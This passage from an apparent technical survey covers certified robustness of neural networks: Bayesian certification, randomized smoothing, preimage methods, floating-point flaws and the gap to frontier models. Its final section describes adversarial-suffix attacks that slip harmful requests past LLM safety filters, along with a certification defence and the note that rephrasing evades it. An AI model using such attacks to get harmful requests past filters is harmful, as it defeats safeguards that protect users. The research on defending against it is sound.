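A wider box, extending five standard deviations either side of each weight's mean, holds 56% of the posterior even for a million weights, but bound propagation must then prove a much larger set of networks safe. This is feasible mainly when the standard deviations are tiny. In the MNIST networks from the 2020 paper, the standard deviations were about 0.00001, so the networks were almost deterministic.

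Wicker and colleagues reported lower bounds above 0.97 for four properties of a collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden neurons, and above 0.9 for more than half of 100 MNIST images on a network with two layers of 256 neurons. Batten and colleagues found that the paper's figures were large overestimates because of an error in the code, though not in the method. The code combined the boxes separately for each weight, then multiplied the results across weights. For example, with two weights, two boxes in opposite corners might each cover half of each weight's distribution. Each box would then hold a quarter of the posterior, so the correct total would be a half, but the code would return 1. Batten and colleagues asked two other researchers to check the code without hinting at an error, and both found the same error.

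Batten and colleagues also improved the method by starting with a small box and enlarging it as long as bound propagation can prove it safe. A second version uses gradients to enlarge the box further in directions that are unlikely to reduce the margin. The table compares both versions with the corrected original, using the same number of bound-propagation runs for each. The percentages are average lower bounds on probabilistic safety.

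| Data | Layers × neurons | Largest input change | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST | 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST | 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST | 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| MNIST | 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

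Growing boxes help a lot on networks with one hidden layer but little on the larger ones. None of the three methods certifies anything for the largest MNIST network, even for an input change of 0.001, which is a quarter of one grey level. The CIFAR-10 test allows no input change, so its bound covers only uncertainty about the weights, and only the last three layers of that network are Bayesian.

### Certifiable training and averaged decisions

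Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, changed the training instead. The likelihood, which scores how well a set of weights explains a training example, is normally computed only at the example itself. Their version also includes a lower bound, computed by bound propagation, on the worst score within a given distance of the example. The posterior then gives more probability to weights that are robust as well as accurate.

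With this training, certified accuracy reached 75% on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) at a distance of 0.1, and 50% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255. These figures are for the averaged prediction of a finite number of sampled networks, so the method does not have to cover a continuous posterior with boxes. They are respectable for Bayesian networks, but the non-Bayesian CNN-7 from the alpha-beta-CROWN runs reached 66% on CIFAR-10 at twice that distance.

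Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, combine the two kinds of guarantee and add upper bounds. For a lower bound on the averaged decision, they multiply each box's posterior probability by the lowest probability that any network in the box gives the right class on any permitted input. They then add up the results, taking the right class's probability to be 0 in the part of the posterior that the boxes don't cover. The upper bound uses the highest probability in each box, and 1 for the uncovered part.

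They applied the method to 40 Bayesian networks for collision avoidance, dividing the input space into 1.8 million regions. They report that 74% of the regions were safe (probabilistic safety above 0.98) and about 21% were unsafe (below 0.05). The computation took 61 hours. For a network with 471,000 parameters that sorted traffic signs into two classes, they report that 53.8% of 250 test images were certified as correct at 2/255. This network's accuracy was only 72%. Ordinary training raised accuracy to 98%, but they could not certify any images for the resulting network.

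The same method can certify that a network's confidence stays low, which is useful for inputs that belong to no class. Wicker and colleagues report that for 398 of 400 images of random noise, no change of up to 2/255 could raise either class's probability above 0.55.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the method as described. For the collision-avoidance networks, the paper specifies five boxes, each extending 2.5 standard deviations in either direction. With 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, which is fewer than these networks have, five such boxes hold less than 0.01% of the posterior, so they cannot support a lower bound of 0.98. The problem is worse for the image networks, which are larger and used no more boxes. Wicker and colleagues write that the number of boxes must grow quadratically with the number of neurons, but Batten and colleagues' calculation shows that, for boxes of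 fixed width, it must grow exponentially with the number of weights.

Results based on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoid this problem because that training method represents the posterior by a finite list of networks. A box around one of these networks can shrink to a single point and still contain that network's full share of the posterior probability.

### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing works with any classifier f, however large, and needs no access to its weights. The *smoothed classifier* g returns the class that f is most likely to return when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each input value. Lecuyer and others proved a guarantee for such classifiers, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) later proved the best possible one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

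Suppose that f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability p, where p is above 1/2. Then g returns A for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so R = 1.16 when σ = 0.5.

The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and when an attacker shifts x, the whole cloud moves with it. For the worst possible f, the classes are separated by a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with the other class on the side the cloud moves towards. To cut off only 1% of the original cloud, this boundary must be 1.16 away from x. After a shift of 0.5, class A still gets 91% of the copies. After a shift of 1.16, the centre of the cloud lies on the boundary and A has lost its majority. This is therefore the largest radius that can be guaranteed if only p is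 known about f.

Smoothing also solves DeepAgn's problem of proving a Lipschitz constant when the weights are secret. Cohen and colleagues cite a more general result that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any f. Smoothing changes the classifier so that this constant is known in advance, and a single value of p then gives a radius that covers all input dimensions at once.

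That value has to come from sampling, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the network assigns class A to 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, the limit is about 0.989 and the radius falls from 1.16 to about 1.14. If the limit is 1/2 or lower, the procedure abstains. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier.

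Certifying a large radius requires many noisy copies of the input. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, and using ten times as many copies raises it to 4.35σ.

Predictions need far fewer copies than certificates. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of the images because the leading class was not far enough ahead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this rule by moving an image close to the edge of the certified radius, where p may be only slightly above 1/2 and the program will often abstain even though g's answer has not changed.

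Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| Euclidean radius | σ | Accuracy of g | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and no other certified defence had worked on it at full resolution. A radius of 1.0 allows 100 values to change by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

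*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the sum of all absolute changes to the input, it reports 86.1% at a distance of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. However, the new method passes the noise through a locally linearized copy of the network. The resulting certificate applies to the real network only if the linearization error is also bounded, so the figures may not be directly comparable with Cohen and colleagues' guarantee.

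### The maximum norm in high dimension

Most of the verifiers' results concern the maximum norm, which limits the change to each input value separately. If all d values change by ε, the Euclidean length of the change is ε√d. A full-size ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. The radius of 1.16 therefore covers changing every value by only 1.16/388, or about three quarters of one colour level.

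A guarantee at 2/255 requires a Euclidean radius of about 3, and Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of the images at that radius. A guarantee at 8/255 would require a radius of about 12. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies were classified the same way, σ would have to exceed 3, which is three times the full range from black to white. Noise that strong would leave very little of the picture visible.

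Cohen and colleagues' partial answer is that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the noise, so the larger picture can tolerate four times the σ. Its certified radius can therefore be four times as large, which matches the growth in √d. Higher resolution thus need not weaken the guarantee in the maximum norm, though it doesn't make the guarantee strong.

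They also suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. With Gaussian noise, the class probabilities alone cannot certify anything beyond the Euclidean ball, so they cannot certify a cube too large to fit inside it.

### Objections and replies

Cardelli and colleagues count Cohen and colleagues' method among those that assume a distribution over inputs. They argue that such methods may not suit safety-critical uses, because adversarial examples can occupy a negligible part of the input space. This is a fair criticism of methods that estimate how often a network fails on random inputs, but it does not apply to the smoothing theorem. In randomized smoothing, the noise is part of the classifier, and the guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, however rare.

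A better objection is that smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier g and proves nothing about the original classifier f. *Position* (2025), a paper on why certified robustness does not yet amount to security, makes the same distinction. Someone who has to approve an existing flight controller cannot use a certificate for a different classifier. Deploying g instead would answer this objection in principle, but g needs many runs of f for each prediction, sometimes abstains and is less accurate at high noise levels. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) also cites a 2021 finding that smoothing shrinks decision regions and makes accuracy uneven across classes.

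The Bayesian methods have an advantage over smoothing because they account for the uncertainty that the data leave about the weights. But every certificate relies on an approximate posterior, and the choice of approximation affects the result. In Cardelli and colleagues' tests with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or a fitted Gaussian posterior, robustness fell gradually as the permitted change grew. With dropout, which approximates the posterior by switching off random neurons, it dropped sharply from 1 to 0.

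Using the approximate posterior is reasonable when the system averages its decisions over that posterior or draws a network from it at random, because that is the posterior the system actually uses. But 98% can be read as the chance that the true relationship in the data is safe only if the posterior itself is right.

The restriction to small networks limits the box method more than it limits Bayesian certification in general. Wicker and colleagues reject statistical bounds because they may not be enough where safety is critical. Yet at the same precision of 0.075, reducing the risk of a false estimate from 7.5% to 0.1% only raises the number of sampled networks from 292 to 676. Cardelli and colleagues' method works with any verifier for ordinary networks, so a user could replace DeepGO with alpha-beta-CROWN and count every timeout as unsafe. This would give a conservative estimate and take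 several hundred ordinary verification runs for each input region.

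## Whether local robustness is worth proving, and whether it matters for frontier models

Most of the certificates compared so far concern the neighbourhood of a single input. Critics would still question how relevant the answers are to safety, even if a verifier could settle every such query instantly.

### The case against local specifications

A proof of local robustness covers only inputs near one chosen input. An engineer can repeat the proof for 10,000 test images, but a car's camera will record other images, and hardly any of them will fall inside a proved region. Huang and colleagues accepted this limit in the DLV paper, where they defined safety for an individual decision without considering how likely different inputs are.

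This is true of proofs made in advance, but a fast certifier can also check each input as it arrives. Suppose it proves that the network gives the same class to every image within ε of the one received. If an attacker changed the original image by at most ε, the original is also in that region, so the attack did not change the class. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports checks that take milliseconds per input on small networks. The system still needs a fallback for inputs that fail the check.

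A robust answer can be wrong. For example, a network that classifies every image as a stop sign has an infinite maximum safe radius. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only robust predictions that are also correct, but it requires labelled images, and the images a car encounters on the road are unlabelled.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of whether two images look the same to a person. Brightening a 32 × 32 colour image by 25 levels changes it by 1,386 levels in Euclidean distance. Repainting ten pixels by 200 levels in each colour changes it by only 1,095, yet that can be enough to turn the 3 on a small speed-limit sign into an 8. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that image classifiers have no formal specification in the usual sense, because they are judged against human perception. DLV leaves the choice of region to the user.

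Many real failures lie outside any small region of this kind. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) illustrates how hard traffic signs can be to read with a sign on which someone had altered the digit 3. Like graffiti and sunbeams, this alteration changes a few pixels a lot, while the usual specification covers only small changes to each pixel.

These criticisms are largely right about small regions around test images. But a verifier can work with any input set that it can bound, so the criticisms are reasons to choose better specifications rather than give up on proofs.

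### Whole regions of states

The ACAS Xu specifications avoid most of these problems because engineers can state what the network should do across a large region of physical situations without referring to any test point.

Ladner and colleagues describe a control-certificate benchmark, cersyve, that goes further by requiring specifications to hold for every state in a bounded state space. Each network combines a controller, a model of the system's dynamics and a learned certificate that marks a set of states as safe. The verifier must prove that every state in this set respects the safety constraints and that the system, once in the set, never leaves it. The systems have two to six state variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

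Another benchmark, on the stability of a quadrotor drone, models the drone's dynamics with a small ReLU network trained to approximate its equations of motion. A proof therefore applies to this network, and carries over to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

Images have too many inputs for this approach, but a specification can restrict how an image changes. DeepGame changes selected features of an image, though it still measures the result by pixel distance. Marabou's developers instead place a generator network in front of a digit classifier. The generator produces slanted versions of a digit, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier gets all of them right. Changes defined this way are more meaningful than those defined by pixel distance, provided the generator produces the changes that occur in practice.

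The input changes covered by a proof can be very small. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, has specifications for camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. Guarantees for such small changes are of little use against ordinary camera shake.

### Measuring the share of inputs that pass

A yes-or-no specification fails if even one input violates it. The Oxford group's more recent work estimates how much of the input set meets the condition. The *preimage* of a condition is the set of inputs whose outputs satisfy it, and the group's tool, PREMAP, approximates this set from inside or outside. The method, described in *PREMAP* (2024), uses the same kind of linear bounds and splits as alpha-beta-CROWN.

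If x ranges over [-2, 2] in the earlier example, where the margin is 1.5 - |x|, an ordinary verifier reports a counterexample, such as x = 2, and stops. Linear bounds over the whole interval guarantee only that the margin is at least -0.5, which certifies no part of the interval. Splitting at 0 makes the bounds exact, as before, and they show that the network is right whenever x lies strictly between -1.5 and 1.5, which is three quarters of the interval.

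In larger networks, each case gives a region with flat faces, and every input inside it provably meets the condition. Further splits enlarge the proved part, so the user can stop at any time. In the table below, coverage is the share of the true preimage that has been proved, estimated by sampling. Cartpole is a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart.

| Problem | alpha-beta-CROWN | Time | PREMAP coverage | Time |
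|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, narrow range | proved | 3.3 s | 100% | 1.1 s |
| Cartpole, wide range | counterexample | 6.9 s | 94.9% | 3.6 s |
| MNIST, distance 0.026 | proved | 3.4 s | 100% | 2.6 s |
| MNIST, distance 0.04 | undecided | 267.1 s | 100% | 3.0 s |

The second row shows PREMAP's advantage, since it describes nearly all the states in which the controller acts correctly, while alpha-beta-CROWN supplies a single failure. In the last row, PREMAP has not proved the specification that alpha-beta-CROWN left undecided. Coverage of 100% means that no sampled input fell outside the proved regions, and a small gap could still contain a counterexample.

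PREMAP can also check whether a network gives the right output for a required share of inputs. In one test, an aircraft is climbing while another, below it, descends, so the right advice is "clear of conflict". PREMAP proved in 5.6 seconds that a network with 21 hidden neurons gives this advice in at least 90.8% of the states considered. The remaining states may be unsafe or just unproved. Cardelli and colleagues' objection to average-case guarantees applies to this measure too, because a 99.9% share would not reassure a pilot if the other 0.1% contained the near-collisions.

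Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) extend the method to stickers and graffiti in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. They let a rectangle of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels take any colours and ask which patterns leave the classification unchanged. The changes can be as large as those in real attacks, but only inside the rectangle. The share of cases in which the tool reached 90% coverage within ten minutes rose from 36% to 70% on a small convolutional network for traffic signs, and from 50% to 85% on a fully connected network.

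The images were only 32 × 32 pixels, and the convolutional network had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, but its first layer alone had 28,800 ReLUs. Björklund and colleagues also added confidence intervals for the sampled volumes. With 2,000 samples, these intervals were less than one percentage point wide in most tasks. Users can give more weight to likely or dangerous inputs, which partly answers the objection about rare failures, but they have to know which inputs those are.

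### Robustness in language

One of the clearest arguments against local robustness comes from the group itself. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) examines what happens when researchers transfer the idea from images to text. A language network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the usual specification requires the network to give the same answer for every point near each word's embedding.

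Almost none of the points in the region correspond to a word, so a misclassified point that no text can produce may block the proof. A harmless paraphrase, such as "an enjoyable thriller" for "the movie was good", lies far outside the region. The region may also contain words that should change the answer, because embeddings often place "good" and "bad" close together.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose *semantic robustness* instead. A linguistic rule, such as negation, generates new sentences from an old one, and the network should be about as accurate on these as on ordinary sentences. They tested small networks of about 40,000 parameters that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The last column shows accuracy on negation after further training with examples of it.

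| Network | Ordinary reviews | Simple negation | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 89.9% | 40.3% | 40.6% |
| Convolutional | 90.8% | 40.3% | 42.5% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 91.0% | 47.7% | 63.9% |
| Self-attention | 89.6% | 47.9% | 59.5% |

Training for local robustness did not reliably help networks handle negation or mixed sentiment. On generated sentences, it raised a convolutional network's accuracy on negation from 37.5% to at most 49.5%, still no better than guessing. A fully connected network's accuracy on reviews with mixed sentiment fell from 47.1% to below 30%. BERT, a much larger language model, reached 79% on negation without any training for robustness, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that its pre-training was the main reason.

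Simple negation is no longer a serious test of a language model, but the criticism of the specification does not depend on these particular networks. Semantic robustness, the proposed replacement, is a more relevant property. However, it is an average over generated sentences, so La Malfa and Kwiatkowska measure it by testing rather than proving that it holds.

### Real numbers and floating-point programs

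A deployed program can violate even a well-chosen specification that a verifier has proved. Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.01 to 1,000,000 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0 instead of 0.01.

Murray tested whether such errors can invalidate certificates, using a certifier whose code other researchers had formally verified. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and certifies an input if the margin exceeds a Lipschitz constant times the permitted distance. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At distances people normally use, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none.

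The result changed when Murray tampered with the weights. Adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer makes almost no difference in real arithmetic. In floating point, rounding at that size loses small differences that determine the class. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a distance of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within that distance that the program classified differently. On CIFAR-10, the same attack refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

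Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin that allows for the rounding error at every input within the permitted distance. This loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of those lost. ERAN also accounts for rounding, but its GPU version certifies almost nothing in 32-bit arithmetic on four of the five image networks Murray tried.

The problem also affects DeepGO and DeepGame, which both rely on a Lipschitz constant. A floating-point network doesn't have one, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The tools' guarantees therefore apply to the ideal network, not the program they run, unless the user adds a similar allowance for rounding.

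Verifiers can also give wrong results. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, constructed 225 problems whose robustness they could prove by hand. They ran five verifiers on these problems, including alpha-beta-CROWN and Marabou. Several verifiers reported counterexamples that could not exist, mostly because they tolerated small numerical errors. In a separate test on networks known not to be robust, a popular verifier returned false proofs because of a bug, which its developers have since fixed. False proofs are more dangerous than false counterexamples, because a user can check a counterexample by running the network.

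VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 for a related reason. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples whose inputs violated the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a specification while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Now a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers' run uses floating-point arithmetic, so borderline verdicts may still depend on the software.

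### The distance to frontier models

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as these transformers and over a thousand times as many as VGG16, the largest network in the competition.

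Murray mentions recent work that applies Lipschitz-based certification to much larger networks, with billions of parameters. But these certificates still concern robustness to small input changes, which is seldom the property that matters for a chatbot. A more relevant property would be that the chatbot gives no dangerous advice, but nobody knows how to write that as a condition on a network's output scores.

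In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, so they guarantee something about the physical world only if the model of that world is accurate. Dickson also argues that no sufficiently accurate model exists for threats that involve biology or human behaviour. The 2025 position paper on certified robustness warns that people may rely on a "guaranteed" system for more than its certificate covers.

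Kwiatkowska and Zhang make a more modest claim than the one Dickson attacks. Because certification is resource-intensive, they recommend it only for safety-critical or security-critical settings, and simpler diagnostic methods elsewhere. They also regard proofs as one part of an assurance process that needs regulation and clear accountability. This is a good argument for verifying a traffic-sign reader, but most uses of a chatbot would be left to other methods.

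*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, offers a more ambitious reply. Its co-authors include Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. The paper proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification in the model. The quadrotor benchmark is a small example of this approach. The approach answers the complaint that pixel distances are irrelevant, but it depends entirely on the world model, which is where Dickson expects it to fail.

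Writing the proofs may be easier than deciding what to prove. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the machine-checked theory behind the floating-point certifier, and personally checked the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements. If AI systems can do most of the proving, an engineer could ask a frontier model for a small controller and a proof about it, without having to verify the frontier model itself. People would still have to decide whether the proved property is the one they need.

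### Filters, components and samples

Another way around the size problem is to verify a small network that screens inputs to a larger one. Marco Casadio and colleagues, who designed VNN-COMP's sentence-classification benchmark, suggest using verified models this way for language systems. Their classifiers have about 4,000 parameters each. One detects when people ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical queries.

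Both classifiers take as input an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the text. For each sentence, Casadio and colleagues generate rewordings, draw the smallest box around their embeddings, and use a verifier to try to prove that the classifier assigns the right class to every point in the box. The proof makes the filter more predictable, but it does not show that the filter will catch every relevant sentence, because a new rewording may fall outside the box and the language model is unverified.

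Troxell and colleagues suggest verifying components of language models separately and combining the certificates. Their tests included 35 problems with single attention modules, the parts of a transformer that relate words to one another. The verifiers alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved all 35, while Marabou could not process any. Combining the certificates across a full model is still a proposal, and the bounds would have to stay tight through many layers.

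Some guarantees treat the language model or its filter as a black box. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues consider attackers who append meaningless text to a harmful request to get it past a filter. Their method deletes words or word fragments from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter on every shortened version. If the attacker added no more than the method deletes, one version is the original request, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original. The guarantee holds for a filter of any size, but an attacker can avoid it by rephrasing the request.

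Statistical certificates cover a wider range of behaviour. Isha Chaudhary and colleagues, including ERAN's developer Gagandeep Singh, sample prompts from a specified distribution and calculate a confidence interval for how often a language model gives an unbiased answer. The model's size affects only the compute needed to run it. But if 10,000 sampled prompts produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, which allows about 300 failures a day at a million prompts a day. The bound also doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random.
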